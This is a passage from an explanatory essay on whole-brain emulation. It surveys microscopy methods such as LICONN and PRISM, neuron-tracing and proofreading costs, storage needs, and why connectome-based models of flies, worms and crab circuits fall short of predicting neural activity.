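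| Beam-deflection microscope (projected speed) | 200 | 0.69 years | about 1,700 years |

These times leave out cutting, staining and tracing, and the figures in the last row are based on a speed the microscope's builders projected. Still, they suggest that a large research budget could cover imaging a mouse brain. For a human brain, even the fastest system would have to become more than a hundred times faster or cheaper to finish within ten or fifteen years.

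### Electron beams, light or X-rays

Two other kinds of microscopy might be faster or reveal more. The table compares them with electron microscopy, mostly using figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion and light microscopy | X-ray microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Voxels about 4 nm wide and 30–45 nm deep in the largest samples | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth, after 16-fold expansion | Under 40 nm, in small frozen samples |
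| Speed | 100–200 million voxels a second from a 91-beam microscope | 17 million voxels a second from a standard microscope | 1 mm³ a minute, at a resolution too coarse for synapses |
| Molecules shown | Very few | More than 20 proteins in one sample | Few so far; mostly the density of tissue and stain |
| Main difficulty | Ultrathin sections and expensive instruments | Distortion as the tissue swells | Scarce facilities and radiation damage |

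X-rays penetrate deep into tissue, so technicians can image pieces several cubic millimetres in size. After the scan, they can examine the same tissue with another instrument. But high-resolution work generally requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many research groups compete to use.

An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays. At its reported speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, this would take a little over two years. It can scan this fast because its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so each covers 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel. The resulting map would show where cells lie and where long-range fibres run, but not individual synapses.

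Light microscopes, by contrast, are good at showing molecules. Researchers attach fluorescent dyes to antibodies, each of which binds to one kind of protein, and photograph the glow. This could supply some of the information on receptors and cell types that electron microscopy misses. Resolution used to be the obstacle, because an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart.

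### LICONN: enlarging the tissue instead of sharpening the lens

Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by swelling the tissue in a gel, which carries its proteins apart as it grows. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, developed a version called LICONN that is sharp enough to trace every neuron in a sample. They proceed as follows:

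1. They perfuse a mouse with fixative containing acrylamide, a building block of the gel. It attaches to molecules in the cells, which can then become part of the gel.
2. They slice the brain and treat the slices with epoxides, reactive compounds that stabilise the proteins and give them further anchors.
3. They form a swellable gel throughout the slice and loosen the tissue with heat and chemicals. In water the slice grows to about four times its original length and width. Antibodies can now be added to mark particular proteins.
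4. They add a second gel, which does not swell, to stop the slice from shrinking back, and then a third, which does. After forming each gel they neutralise any leftover reactive groups, because gels that bonded to one another would expand less faithfully.
5. They stain all the proteins with a fluorescent dye and let the slice swell to about 16 times its original length, which is nearly 4,000 times its original volume.
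6. They photograph it with a standard confocal microscope that scans around 300 points at once.

The microscope can distinguish details about 280 nanometres apart across the image and 730 nanometres apart in depth. Because the tissue has been expanded 16-fold, these distances correspond to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original brain.

The team measured tracing accuracy in mice in which a few neurons produce a green fluorescent protein, which showed the true paths of those neurons. Two people traced the same neurons without seeing the green signal. They made one error across 37 stretches of axon totalling 0.88 millimetres, or about 1.1 errors per millimetre. They also found 259 of 289 dendritic spines. In a separate test on tissue from the cortex, an annotator could connect 93 per cent of spine heads to the right dendrite.

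These are good results for a light microscope, but an axon in the designer's brain may run for ten centimetres. At 1.1 errors per millimetre, tracing it would produce about 110 errors, and each one could attach everything beyond that point to the wrong neuron. The error rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single mistake.

LICONN's main advantage is that the same images show both wiring and molecules. Tavakoli and colleagues marked proteins found on the two sides of a synapse, which helps distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the general protein stain, so a larger project might need fewer rounds of antibody staining.

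Its main weakness is speed. The team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need nearly 400 years to image a mouse brain. One faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, but its effective resolution of 250 nanometres is far too coarse for tracing all the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think pairing LICONN's gels with faster optics is a clear way to speed up imaging. Collins and colleagues warn that the gels can distort over long distances or tear during handling. A human brain expanded 24-fold could be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would still have to cut it up, and they could lose tissue at every cut.

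### Following a neuron through thousands of images

Before tracing, software has to align each image with its neighbours. Poor alignment causes many of the later errors, because a fibre that jumps sideways between two images may seem to continue as a different fibre. The best recent methods leave only 0.06 per cent of image pairs misaligned, but a millimetre of tissue cut at 40 nanometres yields 25,000 sections, so about 15 pairs would still be misaligned.

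Other software then identifies which voxels belong to the same neuron. A flood-filling network, for example, starts at a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches what looks like the cell's edge. The software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join separate neurons.

Even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose the software has the same small chance p of losing an axon at each image, independently of the others. Its chance of following the axon correctly through N images is then:

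(1 − p)ᴺ

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a one-millimetre axon at 20 nanometres per image spans 50,000 images. With one error per million images, the software would follow that axon correctly about 95 per cent of the time. A ten-centimetre axon spans five million images, and the software would follow all of it less than 1 per cent of the time. Real errors cluster where tissue is damaged, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains why long fibres are so hard to trace.

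People therefore have to proofread the result. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, correcting just the local branches of one axon from a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes about 40 hours in the largest mouse dataset. At $10 an hour, that costs $400 per neuron, and a mouse has about 70 million neurons. Simpler neurons cost less, and better images help. Proofreading pyramidal axons was about five times more efficient in a newer sample from mouse hippocampus.

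*Autoproof* (2025) describes checking an entire segmentation (the software's division of the images into neurons) as intractable at this scale. Proofreaders instead aim for a chosen level of completeness, such as a set share of connections belonging to adequately reconstructed neurons, so a proofread map can still contain many errors. Somebody would have to decide how complete the designer's map needs to be without knowing which missing branches her skill depends on.

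Better software is quickly reducing the human work. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that one program, RoboEM, costs 400 times less to run than manual annotation and makes a similar number of mistakes. The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research. It generates many possible ways to assemble a neuron's fragments, and a separate model with a wider view scores how plausible each resulting shape is. On axons from mouse cortex, it reduced the error rate about tenfold and let a proofreader cover up to 84 times as much tissue compared with earlier estimates. The test used high-quality electron microscope images, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as a preprint result that others still have to confirm on different data.

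### PRISM: giving each neuron a barcode

Proofreaders are necessary because all neurons look alike where their fibres are thin. If every neuron carried its own label, software could identify which neuron any piece of fibre belonged to without following the fibre. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, a system built on this idea by E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation.

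The researchers give a mouse harmless viruses that carry the genes for 18 different proteins. Each infected neuron receives its own mixture of the genes and makes the corresponding proteins, which fill the cell. If each protein were either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. The researchers then remove the brain and expand the tissue fivefold. They stain for a few proteins, photograph the tissue, wash the stain out and repeat with the next few. Software identifies the combination in each fragment of nerve fibre and joins fragments that match, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

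Zanichelli and colleagues report that, in a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than conventional single-colour labelling. The sample measured about 10 million cubic micrometres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) describe the gain as an improvement in tracing genetically labelled neurons, so the eightfold figure does not cover neurons that the viruses missed.

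Barcodes can be useful even when neurons share them. Twenty-five proteins would give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations, so in a brain of 80 billion neurons about 2,400 neurons would share each one. Most of these would lie far apart, and confusion is most likely when two neurons that touch have the same barcode. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that at least one of them shares its barcode is about 5,000 ÷ 33.5 million, or 0.015 per cent. Across the whole brain, that affects about 12 million neurons, close to the 10 million that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate. They note that location can help to tell such neurons apart.

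The harder problem is getting the barcodes into the neurons. The viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, deliver a similar dose to each, and supply enough protein to the most distant branches. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The calculation above also assumes that all combinations are equally common, but uneven delivery would make some more common than others.

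Neurons can make the proteins only while they are alive, so doctors would have to infect most of the designer's brain with engineered viruses before she died. She would be taking a medical risk to get a clearer scan. If she or her doctors refused, the project would have to rely on tracing neurons by shape, with software such as PATHFINDER.

### What researchers have mapped by late 2026

Researchers have mapped whole nervous systems only in small animals. The table shows the largest maps and how much of each one people have checked.

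| Animal | What is mapped | How far the checking has gone |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | About ten whole nervous systems, covering both sexes and several stages of development | Complete |
| Fruit fly | A female brain, a male brain and nerve cord, and a female brain and nerve cord | Nearly all neurons proofread; many synapses in the newest map not yet assigned |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brains, imaged several times | Proofreading under way |
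| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Over 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons proofread in the original release |

The first worm map, published in 1986, took years of tracing by hand and combined images from several animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

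The newest fly map best shows what "whole nervous system" means in practice. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which *Nature* accepted in May 2026, describes a female fly's brain and nerve cord, cut into 7,010 sections. A team of 155 proofreaders worked about 38.6 person-years over three and a half years. That is about half an hour for each of the roughly 160,000 neurons, compared with the 40 hours for part of a single mouse neuron. Fly neurons are smaller and have simpler shapes than mouse neurons.

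The map accounts for nearly all the neurons the team expected, apart from some in the outermost layer of the visual system, which was missing from the sample. It is much less complete for synapses. The software found 78 per cent of the synapses in a test set, and 13 per cent of those it reported were false. Only 18 per cent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, mostly because the fine twigs that receive signals are hard to attach to their neurons. The connections between types of cell agreed well with those in earlier fly maps, which supports using the map to study flies in general. But this agreement is no evidence that a map has captured the exact connections that differ between individuals, and the designer's skill may depend on those connections.

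The fly map also shows that software can recover some chemistry from electron microscope images. A neural network used the appearance of each neuron's synapses to predict which signalling chemical the neuron releases, and its predictions largely agreed with earlier ones. Researchers have used fly maps to build working models of some circuits.

The mouse map comes from the MICrONS consortium, which recorded the activity of many of the same neurons before killing the animal. It covers 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which helped to lead the work, still described progress in mice as mapping the wiring of part of the visual cortex. The next projects aim to map about ten cubic millimetres, or 2 per cent of the brain. One, led by Harvard, covers part of the hippocampus, and its technical work appears to have continued after changes in US government funding in early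 2025. Another, led by the Allen Institute, covers parts of the loop between the cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, whose human counterpart probably holds some of the designer's working habits.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of the brain as 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another. The first figure is right, because a human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres and a one-cubic-millimetre sample is 0.00007 to 0.00008 per cent of that. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that pace, correcting all 16,000 neurons in the sample would take about 28 person-years, and correcting the 86 billion in a whole brain would take about 150 million.

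### How much data a whole brain produces

At a voxel size of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 voxels along each side, or 10¹⁵ in total. With two bytes per voxel, the raw images take up:

- for a mouse brain, 500 × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte;
- for a human brain, 1.2 to 1.4 million × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 2.4 to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 to 2.8 zettabytes.

A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The figure for a human brain is about 40 million times the 59 terabytes that the strengths of all its synapses might occupy. It is also about a sixth of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025, which one forecast put at 16 zettabytes. Each stain imaged separately adds another dataset of the same size.

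Larger voxels greatly reduce the storage needed because a voxel's volume grows with the cube of its width. At 25 nanometres, a mouse brain needs only 64 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). Collins and colleagues assume 18 nanometres and one byte per voxel, which gives about 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206 exabytes for a human. At 2023 hard drive prices, storage would cost under $1 million for the mouse and about $2.3 billion for the human.

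Compression could bring the costs down much further. One method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without noticeably harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce even the 10-nanometre human dataset to around 20 exabytes. Recording a human brain in a year would then produce about 5 terabits of data a second, well below what particle physicists at CERN already handle. However, the method was tested on whether software could still trace the neurons, and an emulation may need other details too. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that early projects will have to keep enough raw data to show structures inside the cells. Deleting the designer's raw images would be risky because her brain can't be scanned again.

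### What a map of a mouse brain would cost

The 2023 estimate that Schons recalls came from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and is at least seventy times his own figure of $100 million. It includes the $7–21 billion for proofreading and $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A breakdown by E11 Bio (2024) adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software.

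Most of the difference comes from proofreading. Schons reports that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, as the 84-fold improvement suggests, the earlier rate was 67,200 ÷ 84, or 800 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres. At $10 an hour, the two rates imply:

- before PATHFINDER, 625 million hours and about $6.3 billion;
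- with PATHFINDER, 7.4 million hours and about $74 million.

The first result is near the bottom of the Wellcome range, which suggests the calculation is roughly right. The second would still require about 750 people proofreading full-time for five years. It would also leave only $26 million of the $100 million for preparing and imaging the brain, around a tenth of what Wellcome expected to spend on imaging alone. The lower estimate therefore also depends on light microscopes replacing electron microscopes cheaply, or on barcodes eliminating much of the remaining proofreading.

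Each of these changes has experimental support, but from separate experiments on small samples. PATHFINDER achieved its gain on electron microscope images, LICONN on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of expanded tissue, and PRISM on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre with labelled neurons. The $100 million plan depends on the methods working together and staying accurate in a sample at least 50,000 times larger. Collins and colleagues also expect expansion microscopy to become competitive, but in early 2025 they considered electron microscopes the most reliable near-term way to image a mouse brain. A sensible estimate for a mouse today probably lies between the two, and the ten-cubic-millimetre projects should narrow the range.

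At the same cost per unit of volume, the designer's brain, which is 2,400 times larger than the mouse's, would cost $240 billion rather than $100 million. That is several times the tens of billions that Schons expects a first human emulation to cost in total, so his estimate depends on costs falling much further after the mouse.

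## Turning a wiring diagram into an active model

Engineers have already built a working simulation of a computer processor from photographs of its circuits. The processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved a chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a light microscope, and used software and human checkers to list its 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. They did the same for several supporting chips, including the one that drove the television picture. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, report that the resulting simulation could run classic games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

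Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study a brain, for instance by disabling its transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games they tried, and the remaining 385 mattered only for some games. Even those 385 help with simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, so none is specialised for Donkey Kong. The simulation ran even though none of the standard methods they tried revealed how the processor works.

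This supports the idea that people can copy a system without understanding it, but only if somebody understands its parts. The chip's transistors are all of one physical type, and engineers know exactly how that type responds to any input. Neurons come in hundreds of types, respond somewhat randomly and are far more complex. Jonas and Kording note that nobody can yet reconstruct both a neuron's connections and how it responds to its inputs. A scan of the designer's brain would therefore give modellers the equivalent of the transistor list without a description of what a transistor does.

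### What goes into a model neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a neuron. Incoming signals raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the following version to simulate a fruit fly's brain. Here v is the voltage of neuron i and g is the signal it is currently receiving:

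dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Whenever another neuron, j, fires, g changes by w, where:

w = sign × number of synapses from j to i × W

In the first equation, the voltage moves towards the resting level V₀ plus the incoming signal, at a speed set by T. In the second, the signal fades at a speed set by τ. The last line gives the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, which is positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits i. W is the effect of a single synapse.

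In the fly model, the resting level is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so a resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5 milliseconds and W is 0.275 millivolts. With these values, one spike arriving through ten synapses raises the voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts, so seventeen would have to arrive together to make the neuron fire. If its real threshold were −47 millivolts, twelve would be enough, but the wiring would look the same.

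The table shows which of these terms a structural scan can supply.

| Term | What it determines | Can a scan supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | Relative strength of a connection | Yes |
| Sign | Whether the connection excites or inhibits | Partly; software can predict the signalling chemical, but its effect also depends on the receptor |
| W | Effect of one synapse | Partly; larger synapses tend to be stronger, but the scale is unknown |
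| V₀ and threshold | How much input makes the neuron fire | No; these depend on its ion channels |
| T | How long an input affects the voltage | No; this also depends on ion channels |
| τ | How quickly a signal fades | No; this depends largely on receptors |
| Delay before a spike takes effect | Timing | Partly, from the length of the fibre |

This model treats each neuron as a single point and ignores its shape. A more realistic model would use the shapes recorded in the scan, but would also need more values that the scan lacks. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a full mechanical simulation would require the concentrations of dozens of kinds of ion channel on each neuron.

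### A fly's brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues tested how much they could predict from the wiring alone. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same threshold, time constants and delay, taken from earlier work on flies. They took the number of synapses from the connectome and the signs from software that predicts each neuron's signalling chemical. They fitted only W, choosing a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

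The model then predicted which neurons respond to sugar or water, which ones would make the fly extend its proboscis if switched on, and which ones the fly needs for feeding. It also predicted how tastes combine and which neurons make a fly groom its antennae. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, many of them on flies whose neurons they could switch on or off with light, and found that 91 per cent of the predictions were right.

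That percentage makes the model look slightly better than it is, because 106 of the comparisons came from a screen in which most types of neuron had no effect. Only 14 of the 106 types made flies extend the proboscis when switched on. A model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right about the other 92, or 87 per cent. The fly model was right about 101, or 95 per cent. It found 10 of the 14 effective types and wrongly predicted extension for only one other type. On the remaining comparisons, outside this screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

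The model's unexpected predictions are more persuasive. Earlier work suggested that a class of taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt attracts flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would not activate a grooming neuron, despite making 78 synapses onto it. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the correct strengths.

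What the model left out explains some of its mistakes:

- **Resting activity.** Every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting it has no effect. A real neuron that fires steadily can be quietened, which may in turn release other neurons from inhibition. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model missed one cell type that triggers feeding.
- **Neuromodulation.** The model has no neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release to influence one another. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea is unnecessary for feeding. Interfering with Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides had the same effect on flies as silencing it.
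- **Gap junctions.** These are direct electrical contacts between neurons, and the fly images do not show them. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that a model without them may be missing many parallel pathways. Researchers are developing markers that would make them visible.

The results also depend on which connections excite and which inhibit. Glutamate, one of the fly's signalling chemicals, can do either depending on the receptor, but in the model it always inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues made it always excite instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent. Raising or lowering W by 30 per cent did less damage, leaving the model 85 to 88 per cent accurate.

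Wiring and signs therefore explain much of a reflex. But Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and interpret only broad differences between conditions. Those may be enough to predict whether sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis. The designer, though, often chooses between two handles that are almost equally good. If her choice depends on small differences in firing between groups of neurons, a model this coarse could easily get it wrong.

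### Filling the gaps by training

Modellers can also search for the missing numbers by requiring the model to do what the real circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and that synapses connecting the same two types have the same strength. This reduced the number of unknowns to 734.

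They then used deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, to adjust those 734 numbers until the model could estimate how objects move in clips from an animated film, without showing it any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training to get 50 models and compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion. Models with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers were poor at identifying those direction-detecting neurons, and so were trained models that had only a rough diagram of which cell types connect.

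The fifty models had the same wiring but did not all work in the same way. In real flies, a type of neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. In some models it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in a third group to neither. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, a difference of only about 1 per cent. The group that matched real flies had the lowest average error, and models with lower errors generally had more realistic neurons, but choosing a model by its error alone would be risky.

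This could be a serious problem for a model of the designer. If modellers trained its unknown parameters on her past decisions about kettles, several versions might reproduce those decisions about equally well, some by methods she never used. The difference might appear only when the employer asked for a different product. The fly modellers also knew roughly what their circuit was for, but nobody can specify the task of judging proportion as she does except by collecting examples of her judgements. The more the model relies on such examples, the closer it comes to a simulation fitted to her output.

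Mineault makes a related criticism of projects from September 2026 in which enthusiasts used fly connectomes to play video games. In some of them, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome accounts for so much of the performance that the wiring hardly matters.

Recordings have also shown limits to what fly wiring can predict. According to The Transmitter, the neuroscientists Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared models with recordings from the fly's visual system. Many models assume that a larger neuron responds to a larger part of the visual field, but Currier and Clandinin found no such relationship. Cell types that shared some connections did not necessarily respond alike either. Clandinin concludes that models based only on a connectome give a sketch of what a brain area does and are less reliable about individual cell types.

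### Why the worm is still hard to predict

Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, so it should be the easiest animal to model if wiring were enough.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a beam of light and contain a protein that glows when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron is active. They stimulated one neuron at a time, once every 30 seconds, and recorded activity in the rest of the head. Across 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the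 head. In 6 per cent of the tested pairs, stimulating the first neuron changed the second's activity reliably enough to meet their strict criteria.

They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to show larger measured ones, but the agreement was otherwise poor. R² was below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were worse than assigning every pair the average response. Fitting the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding connections that the diagram lacks, improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no detectable response to each other.

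Some of the missing signals bypass synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, where they drift to any cell that has the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals, and the wiring diagram predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms, often in less than a second, but not in the mutants. The neuron RID strongly activated three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to.

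Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, drafted a map of this second network. They combined data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which make its receptor, and which peptides activate which receptors in laboratory tests. They connected two neurons if a peptide from one could plausibly reach a matching receptor on the other. Even under a cautious assumption about how far peptides travel, the map links 34 per cent of all possible pairs of neurons, while synapses link 2.5 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the peptide links join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The map shows possible rather than measured signals, and many may be weak or rare.

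The worm may be an unusually hard case. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides suit such a small animal, and that in larger brains they might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of the brain. The engineered worms were also immobilised and less active than normal ones, and some of the simulation's assumptions could be wrong. But the human brain also has neuropeptides, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that most neurons in the mouse cortex probably make several of them and several receptors. A scan of the designer's brain would need molecular labels for the peptides and their receptors.

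Newer worm models have not removed the discrepancy. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a small core of neurons that control forward and backward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses the wiring to simulate a wider set of neurons, but the resulting groups of neurons differ considerably from those in the measured atlas. That simulation also omits signalling outside synapses.

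### One circuit with several rhythms

Neuromodulators can also make the same wiring behave differently. The best-known example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It produces a fast rhythm that pumps and filters food, and a slower one that moves teeth inside the stomach.

When a neuromodulator such as dopamine reaches these neurons, it opens or closes some of their ion channels and strengthens or weakens some of their synapses. This changes V₀, T, W or the threshold in the equations above, but not the number of synapses. A neuron that used to follow its neighbours may start firing in bursts by itself, and another may leave the fast rhythm and join the slow one. Different neuromodulators therefore produce different rhythms from the same circuit. Randi and colleagues describe this as selecting connections from a "menu of possible latent circuits".

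A wiring diagram of the crab's stomach circuit shows all the connections the crab could use, but not which ones it is using at a given time. The same may be true of the designer's brain, where neuromodulator levels change when she is alert, anxious or tired. Measuring those levels at the moment of death wouldn't help much, because she presumably did her best work in a different state. The model would need to specify which neurons release each neuromodulator, when they release it, and what it does to every type of neuron that detects it.

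### How many brains fit one connectome?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem of unknown parameters mathematically. They started with an artificial network, the teacher, which represents the real brain. A second network, the student, has the same connections but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity and examined how many solutions are possible.

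They found that a connectome often does not determine a network's activity, even when the network must also perform a particular task. Lappalainen and colleagues had seen the same thing when their fly models disagreed about upward and downward motion. Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy when different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

A partial remedy is to record from some of the neurons. Recordings from a small subset can remove the ambiguity, according to the summary of a talk on this theory listed on the seminar site World Wide. Neurons in a network influence one another, so a wrong set of parameters will usually give the wrong activity in some of the recorded neurons. Modellers can reject those sets, and the remaining ones tend to give similar activity in the unrecorded neurons too. For example, when Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the fly models in which T4c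 responded to upward motion, two other types of neuron also behaved correctly.

The theory assumes that the teacher and student follow the same equations. If the real brain also relies on peptides or gap junctions that the model lacks, modellers who fit the recordings could arrive at parameters that compensate for the missing parts. The model might then match every recording but fail in situations the recordings did not cover.

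### Why nobody can record enough of a living human brain

The best current recordings cover only a small fraction of a mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging, the glowing-protein method used in the worm, can follow about one million neurons in a mouse's cortex. This is a little over 1 per cent of the neurons in its brain. The method is also too slow to distinguish closely spaced spikes. Imaging voltage directly can show single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons, and electrodes can record several thousand. No method has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

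To use calcium imaging on the designer, doctors would have to give her neurons a gene for the glowing protein, then open her skull and place a microscope over her brain. Even if they recorded a million neurons, that would be about 0.001 per cent of the total, all of them near the surface. MRI wouldn't help because its resolution is far too coarse.

Nobody knows how large the theory's "small subset" would have to be for a human brain. Passive recording may also not be enough, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that it often fails to determine a model's parameters. They recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring the effect, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, but no surgeon would do this to millions of neurons in a healthy designer.

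### Learning the rule in small animals

Researchers therefore hope to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. Researchers would record and stimulate as many of an animal's neurons as possible, then scan the same animal's brain, including its molecules. With data from enough animals, they could train software to predict each neuron's parameters from its shape, synapses and proteins. They could then use the software on brains they can scan but not fully record.

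*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an early model of 20,089 fly neurons that derived each neuron's electrical parameters from its shape. Researchers still lack the data to learn a reliable rule for doing this. Zanichelli and colleagues call recordings and wiring diagrams from the same animal exceptionally rare, and those that exist often have no molecular labels.

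Some of the rule would probably carry over to humans, because neurons in all animals obey the same physics and many of the molecules are related. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues report that many of the worm's neuropeptides and receptors have clear human counterparts. In brains of all kinds, each neuron also connects to only a small share of the others, which leaves fewer synapse strengths to determine. In tests on artificial networks, Lappalainen and colleagues knew which neurons were connected, but not how strongly, and inferred the rest by training. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When they also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

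The main reason for doubt is that experience shapes much less of a fly's brain than of a human's. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and directly determines much of what a fly does, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* cites experiments in which flies raised in darkness showed no change in the structure or function of the neurons that carry signals out of the visual system, and only subtle changes in visual behaviour. A rule learned from such neurons might describe how evolution built a circuit but be less informative about one changed by a person's twenty-five years of design work.

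Neurons in the fly's visual system also differ physically from human ones. Many never fire spikes, and most are so small that Lappalainen and colleagues could reasonably treat each as a single point. Human cortical neurons have long branches, and signals arriving on the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body. The rule would have to cover these interactions, so researchers would need to learn them from mice or human tissue. They can keep slices of cortex from surgical patients alive long enough to record from some neurons before scanning the slices. These recordings would help adapt the rule to human cells, although a slice has lost most of its normal inputs.

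How much the employer should worry depends on which of the designer's parameters vary from person to person. If practice changed mainly the size and number of her synapses, the scan would record those changes directly. The rule would then only need to supply the general properties of each type of neuron, which may be much the same in everyone. But practice may also have changed how readily particular neurons fire, and a rule that assigns every neuron the average value for its type would erase those changes. Detailed molecular labels might let the rule predict each neuron's value instead.

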